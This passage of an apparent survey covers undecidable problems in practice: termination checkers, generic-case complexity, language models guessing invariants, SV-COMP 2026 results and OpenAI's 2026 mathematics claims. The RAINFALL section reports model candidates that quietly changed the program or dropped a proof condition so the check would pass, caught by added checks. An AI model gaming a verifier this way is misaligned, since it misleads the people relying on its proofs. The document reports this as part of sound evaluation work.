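| SPEC CPU2006 | 15,043 | 39% | 75% |
| cBench | 4,157 | 37% | 79% |
| GNU coreutils | 1,002 | 34% | 54% |
| Mälardalen WCET | 262 | 55% | 94% |

Loopus did worst on coreutils, a set of basic command-line programs. Many of their loops depend on values returned by the operating system, so Loopus lacked information about them, and its poor result doesn't show that they terminate for deep reasons. A loop can also terminate for a simple reason that the programmer didn't intend. Pani and colleagues found a loop in Ghostscript, a program for processing PostScript files, that ended only because a number overflowed, a bug that had gone unnoticed for sixteen years.

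Vardi's explanation fits these loops, but it can't fully explain why most instances are solvable. Nobody wrote the 181 million five-state Turing machines for a purpose, and general deciders settled nearly all of them. The laws in the Equational Theories Project also came from a complete list. Conversely, people often pose a conjecture because they have good reasons to believe it, but those reasons may fall far short of a proof.

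Small size helps too. *Mining Semantic Loop Idioms* reports that in 25 million lines of code, 90% of loops had fewer than 15 lines, and 90% contained no inner loop and had very simple control. In a complete list of instances, the small ones are rarely hard. But hard problems can be surprisingly small. Antihydra has six states, AK(3) has 13 letters, and the Collatz loop fits on a few lines. Long programs can also be manageable, and Astrée checked one of 400,000 lines without a false alarm. Checking a long program usually means answering many small questions, and the program's length is a poor guide to how hard each of them is.

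### Rewriting and recurring structure

Programmers who use a verifier see its failures and change their code until it succeeds. This inflates Z3's success rate on finished Verus projects, but cvc5, a solver the programmers had not adapted their code to, did only slightly worse. Rewriting therefore seems to account for the last few percent of Z3's success rate, although the programmers may also have needed several attempts to find invariants that helped both solvers. (Collections of test problems can have a similar bias.) Nobody could replace a difficult five-state machine with an easier one when determining S(5), because its value depends on every five-state machine.

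Recurring structure explains more of the successes. Two methods settled almost all of the five-state machines, and a few hundred small tables refuted almost all of the false implications in the Equational Theories Project. Neither result depended on an author's intentions or on the freedom to choose easier instances.

Tools built around such structure can do badly on instances that lack it, as Infer did on security flaws in unfamiliar projects. Tools fit the instances they are used on partly because developers study the failures and add what is missing, as Astrée's developers did when they added ellipses to handle digital filters.

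### Problems that are easy on almost all inputs

Mathematicians have also tried to prove that hard instances are rare. *Generic-case complexity, decision problems in group theory and random walks* (Kapovich, Myasnikov and colleagues, 2002) gives a precise definition for this purpose. A set of words is generic if the fraction of all words of at most n letters that belong to it approaches 1 as n grows. A problem has linear generic-case complexity if some algorithm never answers it wrongly and finishes in linear time on every input in a generic set.

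The algorithm may run forever on all other inputs, so even an undecidable problem can have low generic-case complexity. Average-case complexity instead averages the running time over all inputs, which makes sense only if the algorithm always finishes.

One example is a group of William Boone's with an undecidable word problem. Some of its generators, r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub> and so on, satisfy no relation among themselves even if we set all the other generators equal to 1. Given a word, we can therefore delete every letter except these generators and their inverses, then cancel neighbours that are inverses of each other. If any letters remain, the word does not equal 1.

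A random word hardly ever cancels completely. For 100 random letters drawn from two such generators and their inverses, the chance is less than one in a million. The test therefore gives the right answer in linear time for almost all words. The words that make Boone's problem undecidable have a special form that encodes a computation, and they are extremely rare.

Kapovich and colleagues point out how little such a result may mean. The test only produces quick "no" answers and never finds a derivation that shows two words to be equal. They also show that the word problem of any group G becomes generically easy after adding two new generators that commute with everything in G and satisfy no relation with each other. The test then uses only the new generators and ignores G. People who ask whether a particular word equals 1 usually have some reason to suspect that it does, so the words they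 ask about are not random. The theorems about random groups have a similar weakness, except that they assume random relations rather than random words.

### Turing machines that fall off the tape

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proves a result of this kind for Turing machines. The machines use a tape that has a left end and continues forever to the right. The head starts at the left end, and if it tries to move past that end, it falls off and the computation stops. We fix the number of states, n, and choose every entry of the instruction table at random.

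The algorithm runs a machine for at most n steps. It answers if the machine halts or falls off before returning to a state it has already been in, and otherwise it gives no answer. As n grows, the fraction of machines that it settles approaches 1, for the following reason:

1. As long as a machine keeps entering new states, each step uses a fresh random instruction, so the head is equally likely to move left or right.
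2. About half of all machines therefore fall off at the first step. By a theorem of George Pólya, a random walk that starts at an edge eventually falls off with probability 1.
3. If n is large enough, the machine is unlikely to return to an earlier state before this happens.

The fraction grows slowly. By a rough calculation, it reaches 99% only for machines with nearly 50 million states.

This has little bearing on useful programs, because the machines that the algorithm settles stop before repeating a state, so they never complete a loop, and nearly every useful computation needs loops. The proof also fails for tapes that are endless in both directions, like those in the busy beaver problem. For such tapes, Hamkins and Miasnikov could show only that about 13.5% of large machines are easy, namely those with no table entry that leads to the halt state.

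In *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, Valmari (2013) invented a language called SpaciousC++ to illustrate what he calls "an anomaly stealing the result". If the first half of a program's text consists of spaces, the program runs as ordinary C++, and otherwise it halts at once. Programmers could write anything in SpaciousC++ that they can write in C++, but almost all SpaciousC++ programs halt immediately.

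Small details of a programming language can determine whether a tool can settle nearly all programs. Suppose programs run without input and the compiler ignores everything after the end of a program. Most long texts are then short programs followed by ignored text, so a table of answers for short programs can settle any share short of 100%. If programs can instead read the extra text as data, and spaces can be added without changing what they do, Valmari proves that every sound tool fails on a share of programs that does not shrink to zero as programs get longer.

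### Languages in which hard programs stay common

Nancy Lynch excluded such tricks by considering languages that waste little space, as did Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen later in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015). Programs in these languages are strings of bits. A language is optimal if its shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one in any other language. SpaciousC++ is not optimal because it doubles the length of programs.

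Bienvenu and colleagues prove that in an optimal language, no algorithm for the halting problem has a failure rate that approaches zero, or even comes arbitrarily close to it, as programs get longer. Wrong answers and missing answers both count as failures. The proof uses the number H of programs with at most n bits that halt:

1. Anyone who knows n and H can run all these programs until H of them have stopped. The others will never stop, so it is then possible to find a string that no program of at most n bits prints.
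2. H therefore has no description much shorter than n bits. Otherwise, the description and a few instructions would form a short program that prints this string.
3. Suppose an algorithm failed on only one in 2<sup>d</sup> of the programs. Counting its "halts" answers would give H with an error of at most about 2<sup>n−d</sup>, and correcting the error would take about n − d bits.
4. If d were large, this would be too short a description of H. So d cannot grow without limit.

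Lynch's argument gives a stronger result for sound algorithms, provided that a program can translate every other language into this one while adding only a fixed number of bits. Call a string compressible if a program less than half its length prints it. A sound algorithm can prove that a string is incompressible for only finitely many strings. Otherwise, a short program could search for a very long string with such a proof and print it, which would make the string compressible.

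Deciding whether a string is compressible is an instance of the halting problem, since a program can search for a short description of the string and halt if it finds one. Most strings are incompressible, so every sound algorithm fails on almost all of these instances. Written as programs, these instances make up a fixed share of all programs, and no sound algorithm can get its failure rate below that share in the long run.

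The share may be tiny. If the translation adds 100 bits, the argument guarantees failures on only about one program in 2<sup>100</sup>. Both this theorem and the one about falling off the tape describe randomly chosen programs, so a software company can't use either to predict how often its termination checker will fail.

### Certificates, errors and the choice of instances

The undecidable problems discussed so far differ in ways that matter more in practice:

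| Problem | Answer that always has a certificate | Who usually chooses the instances |
|---|---|---|
| Halting of small Turing machines | It halts | Nobody (complete list) |
| Termination of C programs on all inputs | Neither | Programmers |
| Run-time errors | An error can occur | Programmers |
| Formulas that multiply integers, without quantifiers | A solution exists | Verification tools |
| Word problem for groups | The words are equal | Mathematicians |
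| Validity in first-order logic | The formula is valid | Mathematicians |
| Diophantine equations | A solution exists | Mathematicians |
| Equality of types in Swift | The types are equal | Programmers |

When an answer isn't guaranteed to have a certificate, a tool needs some luck as well as time to reach it. Even a guaranteed certificate can be very hard to find, as were three integers whose cubes add up to 42.

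How much a tool can guess depends on the consequences of an error. A programmer loses a few minutes to a false alarm from Infer, whereas one wrong answer among 181 million machines could have led to a false value of S(5). The consequences of an "unknown" vary just as much. A Swift programmer can usually add a declaration and try again, but no one can prove the value of S(6) without determining whether the Antihydra machine halts. A tool that settles 99.99% of its instances would be excellent for a compiler but would still leave the busy beaver problem unsolved.

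### Programs written to defeat a tool

People who write malicious software often obfuscate it to make analysis fail. They rewrite the program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. For example, a writer can add misleading code that runs only if 7y<sup>2</sup> − 1 is a perfect square. It never is, because it leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7, and squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. This proof takes one line, but an analyser that does not find it has to assume the misleading code might run. The writer can use a different fact in every program, or even an unsolved problem such as the Collatz conjecture.

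Obfuscation removes most of the advantages described above. The author still knows a reason but hides it, and avoids the structures the tool was built to handle. Honest programmers revise their code until the tool can handle it, but an attacker with a copy of the tool can keep rewriting a program until the tool fails. Because the problem is undecidable, no fixed sound tool can withstand every such attack.

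A defender can accept only programs that come with a proof. Lean does this for termination, and the programmer has to supply the proof if it is missing. This stops the attack but also rejects some harmless programs.

### What mathematicians do differently

Mathematicians also search for proofs without a method that always works. The mathematician Timothy Gowers notes that determining whether a statement has a proof of up to a given length is NP-complete. The worst cases are therefore probably infeasible even with a length limit, yet people regularly find long proofs. He asks which features of the statements and proofs make this possible, and thinks the question has received surprisingly little attention.

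The instances people meet are mostly solvable partly because people break them up. Gowers (2023) describes how a mathematician trying to prove that P implies Q often guesses a statement R such that P implies R and R implies Q. There may be several candidates for R, so the mathematician has to judge which to try first and when to abandon it. If every step offers ten choices, a blind search for a 20-step proof may have to examine 10<sup>20</sup> sequences, but if R splits the proof in half, the two 10-step searches examine at most 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> in total. Steve Winker's extra conditions served as intermediate statements of this kind for the Robbins conjecture, so EQP had to prove only one of them.

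People also change how they represent a problem. Shehper and colleagues exchanged two letters in a group presentation, and Kinyon and his co-authors restated the AIM conjecture as equations. Most of the tools described so far work within a representation their developers chose in advance, although some can introduce abbreviations or search for useful auxiliary expressions.

Mathematicians look better at solving problems than they are because they choose problems on which they expect to make progress and drop many that prove too hard, and textbooks mostly contain the successes. Attempts to solve every problem on a list, in order, give a fairer picture. People who worked through Turing machines by number of states, or equations by size, got stuck on very short instances, even with computers to help them. Their record doesn't suggest that they can settle questions for which they cannot find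 a proof.

Researchers disagree about whether programmers can write down what mathematicians do. Gowers hopes to use an understanding of human proofs to build a theorem prover from explicit rules. In *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, Azerbayev (2022) expects research into human proofs to be very fruitful but doubts that it will produce such a prover. If he is right, a program may have to learn this judgement from examples. In the abstract of a 2017 talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, Gowers predicted that computers would probably surpass humans at finding proofs "within a small number of decades".

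## Trained heuristics and language models as guessers

A trained model will sometimes be wrong, but a tool that uses one can still be sound if the model only proposes invariants, ranking functions or proofs and a separate program checks them. A bad proposal then wastes time but never leads to a wrong answer, as with the automata that KBMAG guesses.

Training cannot make an undecidable problem decidable. Plain enumeration would eventually find a certificate if one exists, and no model can find one otherwise. The model affects only how long a successful search takes, though it may reduce that time from a billion years to a second.

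### One loop from guess to proof

In this loop, the user decides before every pass whether to continue:

```
x := 1
y := 0
while the user continues:
    x := x + y
    y := y + 1
```

The goal is to prove that x is at least y when the loop ends. The first values of (x, y) are (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 3) and (7, 4), so this looks true. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) explains that an invariant that proves it must hold at the start, stay true after every pass, and imply the goal when the loop ends. An SMT solver can check each condition by searching for a counterexample.

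1. The model proposes x ≥ y. This holds at the start and implies the goal. But the solver finds that a pass can break it: x = 0 and y = 0 lead to x = 0 and y = 1.
2. The model adds x ≥ 1, which excludes that counterexample. The solver finds another: x = 1 and y = −5 lead to x = −4 and y = −4, and x is no longer at least 1.
3. The model adds y ≥ 0. Now x + y is at least 1, y + 1 is at least 0, and x + y is at least y + 1, so a pass preserves all three conditions. The solver finds no counterexample, and the proof is complete.

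The program never reaches either of the two counterexamples, and x ≥ y always holds. The solver rejected x ≥ y because its being true before a pass does not guarantee that it is true afterwards. The counterexamples showed which facts were missing.

### From Code2Inv to language models

Code2Inv, a 2018 system, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to build invariants, which an SMT solver checked. *Loop Invariant Generation* reports that Code2Inv solved 92 of 133 test programs and that language models trained for reasoning solved all 133. It attributes the improvement mainly to the models rather than to the checker.

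Researchers have moved to larger collections because the 133 programs no longer separate good systems from better ones. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 866 tasks from SV-COMP. Its system keeps a guess only if the guess helps a verifier prove the goal. Additional training on invariants and drawing several guesses per program both improved the results. The gain from drawing several guesses is consistent with *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025), which reports that models often need many attempts to produce a correct invariant.

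Ranking functions have a similar history. Some researchers recorded runs of a program and trained a neural network whose output had to fall from each recorded state to the next. An SMT solver then checked whether the output falls on every possible pass. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, point out that this approach depends heavily on which runs the researchers recorded. Their own system, RAINFALL, uses a language model that reads the program's text. One of their examples is this loop, which can start with any whole numbers x and y:

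```
while x > 0:
    x := x - y
    y := y + 1
```

If y starts at −100, x grows for a hundred passes before it begins to fall. The loop has no linear ranking function, but it does have a two-phase ranking function, in which a second quantity takes over once the first has become negative. The model proposed −y for the first phase and x − 2 for the second. UAutomizer, which RAINFALL uses as its checker, returned the counterexample x = 1, y = 1, where both quantities are −1 but the loop still has a pass to run. Given this counterexample, the model replaced x − 2 with x, and UAutomizer accepted the proof.

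The checker also has to prevent the model from changing the problem it was given. One candidate replaced x := x − y with x := x − 1, which makes termination easy to prove, but only for a different program. Another left out the requirement that the second quantity fall. RAINFALL therefore compares each candidate's program with the original and checks that no part of the argument is missing before it calls UAutomizer. On 170 programs, these checks caught 3 altered programs and 16 incomplete arguments, and UAutomizer rejected 5 more candidates.

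Li and colleagues ran RAINFALL and other tools on 358 C programs, each with a single loop, and allowed 30 minutes per program:

| Tool | Proved terminating, of 358 |
|---|---|
| RAINFALL | 333 |
| Loopy (language model without feedback from the checker) | 314 |
| PROTON | 311 |
| UAutomizer | 283 |
| AProVE | 282 |

RAINFALL and Loopy used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. RAINFALL solved 302 programs with the model's first guess and 31 more after up to four repairs. The choice among strong models made little difference. On the set of 170 programs, GPT-5.5 solved 163, DeepSeek 161 and Claude Opus 4.7 160. The weakest of the five models solved 138.

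All 358 programs terminate, so the comparison could not penalise PROTON for answering "terminates" without a proof. The programs come from public collections, so the models may have seen them in training. That could not invalidate RAINFALL's proofs, but RAINFALL might succeed less often on new programs.

Li and colleagues found four programs in the smaller set that RAINFALL solved while AProVE, UAutomizer and two other conventional tools failed. For one of them, the ranking function was N − x + 4 − 4z, which is linear, so the conventional tools had missed a proof of the simplest kind. RAINFALL failed on nine of the 170 programs. In five of these cases, UAutomizer could not finish checking the candidates within a minute, but it confirmed three of the five when given ten minutes. Terminator had also spent almost all its time checking arguments rather than finding them, and a better guesser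 does not eliminate that checking.

### Termination verdicts without a proof

Sultan and colleagues tested what language models can do without a checker for most of their answers. They gave five models the 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025, of which about two thirds terminate on every input. For each program, the model had to answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". The competition's rules reward and punish these answers very unequally:

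| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | 2 |
| Correct "does not terminate" with a valid witness | 1 |
| Correct "does not terminate" without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Under these rules, answering "terminates" raises a model's expected score only if the answer is right more than 94% of the time. Sultan and colleagues therefore also scored the models by a unanimous vote. For each program, they drew ten of a model's 20 answers at random and counted any disagreement between "terminates" and "does not terminate" as "unknown".

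| Model | Score with one answer | Score with ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum score was 4,079. Among the conventional tools, PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219, so with ten votes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came behind only PROTON. GPT-5 gained relatively little from voting because its ten answers disagreed on only 3% of the programs. Qwen3-32B's answers disagreed on 23%, and voting turned many errors that lost points into "unknowns", which did not.

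The models did far worse when they had to supply a witness as proof. A witness in this competition is a graph of program states and lines of code, with a cycle that the program can follow forever. When the models correctly answered "does not terminate", UAutomizer accepted the witness in 41.4% of cases for GPT-5 and 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's graphs always had the right format, so the problem was in how they described the program. These percentages may be somewhat too low, because Sultan and colleagues used only one checker, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers does.

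Claude was also asked for a simpler kind of answer, a formula that describes all inputs on which the program runs forever. On 40 short programs, it gave the right formula in 87% of single attempts and a valid graph in 80%. The 80% is about twice its rate of valid graphs on the whole collection, so much of its difficulty seems to come from longer programs rather than the format. On 40 programs with products and squares, it gave the right formula in 77% of attempts. These results show that Claude can describe endless runs. But a formula counted as right only if it was equivalent to one a person had written for the same program, so this test can't confirm an answer for a new program.

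All models scored lower on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 correctly judged to terminate averaged about 4,400 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while those it wrongly judged to terminate averaged about 13,500. It also failed on 15% of the programs that run several threads at once, compared with almost none of those with simple loops or recursion.

It is unclear how much of the models' success would carry over to other programs, because the tasks and their correct answers were public and the models may have learned some of them in training. Sultan and colleagues argue against this, partly because renaming functions and variables made no difference in a related test. They also point out that the models did worse on longer programs, but this is weaker evidence, because short programs are also easier to memorise. They left a systematic test on rewritten or newly generated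 programs for future work.

The comparison of scores also does not account for differences in computing resources. Each conventional tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. The models ran on much more powerful hardware, the vote required ten answers for every program, and OpenAI does not reveal how much hidden reasoning GPT-5 used.

Li and colleagues' more recent experiments with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 used smaller programs, all of which terminated, and counted a verdict only if it came with a proof. Neither study shows how often a 2026 model would be wrong about termination if nothing checked its answers. An unproved verdict can still be useful as a guess, for example to decide whether a conventional tool should look for a ranking function or a recurrent set first.

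### Open mathematical problems

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check a model's guesses. Several AI-assisted results on busy beaver machines and Diophantine equations were found this way. Collections of such successes don't show how often the models fail. Measuring that requires testing them on a fixed list of problems that weren't chosen to suit them.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a list of this kind. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures he considered important and difficult from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the given statement or its negation and uses no forbidden axioms. Like RAINFALL's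 comparison of program texts, this check prevents the system from passing by proving something easier.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
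| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

A few more attempts of the same kind solved some problems but not most. Astra's 172 attempts on the others all failed. The whole experiment cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

A model that fails this test may still be able to find an ordinary proof. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page argument, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. Progress on the list has also been quick. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, with many of the solutions coming in a single release from OpenAI.

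OpenAI made a series of larger claims in the same months, and independent checking had reached a different stage for each:

| Date in 2026 | Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | Lean proofs of all ten |
| 8 September | A solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids | A Lean proof that differs from the paper |
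| 6 October | 372 groups of related results | Lean proofs of about 42% of the main results |
| 26 October | The local smoothing conjecture, about waves | A Lean proof |
| 26 October | A refutation of the exponential time hypothesis | A Lean proof, with expert review under way |
| 26 October | A proof that Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | Unpublished |

Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files for the ten August results contain no unproved steps. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new, so someone must check. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions in published papers that Bloom did not know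 about.

The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a formal proof can differ from the readable version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code does not correspond to the published paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. If he is right, the problem is solved, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

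OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three of them within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised another 14. Andrew Sutherland, who helped find the three cubes that add up to 42, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

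OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published roughly one group of results for every eleven problems. This ratio is not a success rate, because a group can answer more than one question and the company chose which results to publish. Sutherland has urged OpenAI to name the problems that the model failed to solve. Such a list would help show whether the solved problems had anything in common, such as having short proofs or closely resembling known results.

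The evidence for the claims of 26 October is just as uneven. OpenAI has published the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, and RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) says the company converted it to Lean within a day. The claimed 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory is still with a committee of five physicists who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it is a proof.

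The exponential time hypothesis states that any algorithm for the problem SAT solvers work on needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, even if every clause has only three parts. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, will review OpenAI's refutation. If they confirm it, a faster algorithm exists, though it may still be too slow to use. This would change what researchers believe about how hard a decidable problem is, but it would not make any undecidable problem decidable.

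## What verification competitions show about the unsolved remainder

AI companies seldom name the problems their systems failed to solve, but the organisers of verification competitions publish every failure. SV-COMP, which supplied the termination tasks for several of the comparisons above, is the largest competition for software verifiers.

### How SV-COMP scores an answer

Each SV-COMP task consists of a program, a property to check and the expected answer. The 36,402 tasks with C programs in 2026 covered six properties, including termination and reachability, which here means whether the program can ever call a particular function. The points and the 15-minute limit already described for termination apply to all six, according to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026).

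A verifier loses 16 points for a false alarm, and one wrong proof cancels the points from 16 correct ones. Where the rules require a witness, a separate program called a validator must confirm it. A validator has 90 seconds to check a violation and five minutes to check a proof.

The table lists the winner of each category. "Solved" means that the tool earned points for the task.

| Category | Tasks | Winner | Solved | Correct but unconfirmed | Wrong |
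|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) | 365 | 2 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 3,834 (92%) | 11 | 2 |
| Programs with several threads | 3,124 | Deagle | 2,513 (80%) | 19 | 4 |
| Integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 6,700 (82%) | 22 | 0 |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 162 | 1 |
| Software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 (44%) | 28 | 0 |

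PROTON's 162 unconfirmed answers all concern programs that run forever, because the 2026 rules did not require a witness for "terminates". PROTON never wrongly answered "terminates", although its test for termination is unsound. This is weak evidence of how it would do on new programs, because its developers could try it on the competition's tasks beforehand.

Unconfirmed answers matter more in reachability. The runner-up, ESBMC-kind, solved 7,273 tasks and gave another 2,456 correct answers that no validator confirmed. With those included, it gave more correct answers than CPAchecker. A year earlier it had only 599 unconfirmed answers. Since then, the organisers had cut the time for checking a proof from 15 minutes to five and stopped accepting an older witness format from active teams, which may explain much of the increase. For these programs, the tool has the right answer and lacks only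 a certificate that another program can check quickly.

### Infer's score of −131,447

Infer, the analyser that Meta uses in code review, scored −131,447 in reachability, where the maximum was 23,331. According to SV-COMP's detailed scores, most of the loss came from Hardness, a subcategory of 6,789 programs, none of which can reach the forbidden function. Infer scored −104,028 there. At a penalty of 16 points each, it must have raised at least 6,502 false alarms.

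Infer's false alarms were errors under any scoring rule, but the number of points it lost depends on the penalty. With a penalty of one point per false alarm, it would have lost about 6,500 points in Hardness. The competition task also has little to do with Infer's purpose, and the rate at which developers fix the problems it reports during code review is better evidence of its usefulness.

A good score can be just as misleading. Infer scored 375 points on 749 multithreaded programs that the competition checked for memory safety. Of these programs, 716 are safe, and "safe" needed no witness, so a tool that always answered "safe" would have scored 376. On the 668 multithreaded programs checked for integer overflow, a tool that always answered "no overflow" would have scored 1,064, more than all but two of the real tools.

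### What the tools solve together

CPAchecker solved 21,632 of the 36,402 tasks (59%), more than any other medallist. UAutomizer solved only 16,550 but won the overall ranking, because the overall score weights all six categories equally, whatever their size.

Different tools fail on different tasks. The six category winners solved 24,800 tasks between them, which is a lower limit on what all the tools solved together. The scores by subcategory raise this limit:

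1. In Hardness, a correct answer earns 2 points. VeriAbsL, whose developers no longer compete, scored 11,788 there, so it solved at least 5,894 of the programs. CPAchecker solved at most 4,330 of them.
2. CPAchecker therefore solved at least 3,723 reachability tasks outside Hardness. Together, the two tools solved at least 9,617 of the 14,375 reachability tasks.
3. In software systems, taking the best tool in each subcategory gives at least 2,346 tasks, compared with Mopsa's 1,920.

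With these improvements, the total is at least 26,790 tasks, or 74%. The true number is probably higher, and anyone could calculate it from the 29.5-gigabyte archive of individual runs released with *Results of the 15th Intl. Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026).

Other tools thus solved at least 5,158 tasks that CPAchecker missed, more than a third of its failures. Some improvement is therefore possible by combining existing methods well, without inventing new ones. Combining tools is harder than adding up their successes afterwards, because the combined verifier has to select which tool's answer to use. Nacpa, a verifier that runs other verifiers, scored −40,158 in Hardness, which means it raised at least 2,510 false alarms. CPAchecker scored 8,628 on the same programs.

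### Why results on systems code lag

The software systems category contains code from real projects, and the tools' success varies enormously between them:

| Code and property | Tasks | Best score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| uthash (hash tables), integer overflow | 27 | 50 | 54 |
| Linux drivers, termination | 215 | 201 | 257 |
| Linux drivers, reachability | 2,318 | 3,456 | 4,440 |
| BusyBox (command-line programs), integer overflow | 65 | 14 | 100 |
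| GNU coreutils, memory safety | 163 | 26 | 231 |
| Intel TDX module, reachability | 836 | 71 | 1,014 |

At least 1,728 of the 1,920 tasks that Mopsa solved were reachability questions about Linux drivers, so tasks are not unsolvable simply because they involve real code.

The Intel TDX module, which helps to isolate virtual machines from each other, accounts for much of the low overall rate. The organisers increased the number of TDX tasks from 146 in 2025 to 836 in 2026. They also introduced a function that fills a block of memory with arbitrary values, and they plan further tasks to encourage developers to support it. Of the 25 tools that ran on the TDX tasks, 15 scored 0, including Mopsa, Symbiotic and UAutomizer. This suggests that the tools lack support for features of the code, because if the only obstacle were hard proofs, some of these tools would probably have solved some of the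 tasks. Without the TDX tasks, Mopsa's success rate would be 54% instead of 44%.

The results on BusyBox and coreutils are harder to explain from scores alone. The verifiers may lack the same information about the operating system that Loopus lacked on coreutils. If so, better descriptions of library functions would help them more than stronger reasoning would.

Many of the failures also involve faults that a finite run would expose. In 658 of the 836 TDX tasks, the program can reach the forbidden function. Across all categories, 11,835 programs violate the property being checked, and CPAchecker found 7,668 of these violations. At most 973 of the 4,167 it missed involve programs that run forever. In the rest, a search through all possible runs would eventually find the fault, though it might take far too long.

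### Results from 2024 to 2026

The set of tasks has grown quickly, so rising numbers of solved tasks don't show that the tools have improved. *Software Verification* (Beyer, 2021) counted 15,201 tasks with C programs, less than half of the 2026 total. The next table gives the largest share of tasks that any of the top three tools solved in each category. The shares are calculated from the 2026 results, Beyer's report for 2024, and *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025). The 2024 shares are slightly too low because that year's totals include about 750 tasks that the jury excluded from scoring.

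| Category | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 63% | 61% | 56% |
| Memory safety | 87% | 94% | 92% |
| Programs with several threads | 64% | 79% | 80% |
| Integer overflow | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| Termination | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Software systems | 53% | 51% | 44% |

The best results in each category add up to 68% of all tasks in 2024, 72% in 2025 and 68% in 2026. The organisers used the same type of processor and the same time limit in all three years, so faster hardware did not affect these figures.

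The two largest increases mostly reflect changes in the competition. The increase for multithreaded programs came in 2025, when Deagle returned after the jury had disqualified it in 2024. Dartagnan, the 2024 winner, solved roughly the same number of tasks each year, with 2,086 in 2024, 2,012 in 2025 and 2,052 in 2026.

Integer overflow comes closest to a fixed set of tasks, since the total stayed near 8,200. The winner, UAutomizer, raised its score there from 73% of the maximum in 2024 to 83% in 2025. CBMC, an older tool that did not compete actively in either year, rose from 44% to 54%. Because CBMC gained about as much without anyone preparing it for the competition, most of the increase probably came from changes to the tasks or to the checking of witnesses.

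The decline in reachability is also partly due to a change in which tools competed. VeriAbsL won the category in 2024 and then dropped out of the ranking, although the organisers continued to run it. In 2026 it still scored 12% higher than the official winner, CPAchecker.

PROTON's termination score has stayed between 88% and 90% of the maximum since 2024. RAINFALL did much better than UAutomizer alone on another collection, so PROTON's steady score does not show that termination provers have reached a limit.

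### More time, easy tasks and known answers

An unsolved task may need more than 15 minutes, as some Windows drivers did with Terminator. But most successes in the competition come quickly. In 2026, CPAchecker averaged 40 seconds per solved task and UAutomizer averaged 57 seconds. Doubling the time limit would therefore probably add only a modest number of solved tasks, though these averages don't rule out a large group that would need several hours.

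Success rates also depend heavily on which programs people contribute. According to SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks*, several research and development groups supply the programs, and organisers and participants remove or repair unsuitable ones. Some collections are very large and uniform. In memory safety, 3,271 of the 4,145 tasks come from Juliet, a suite of small artificial test programs. CPAchecker solved all of these but only 543 of the other 874, so its success rate of 92% falls to 62% without Juliet.

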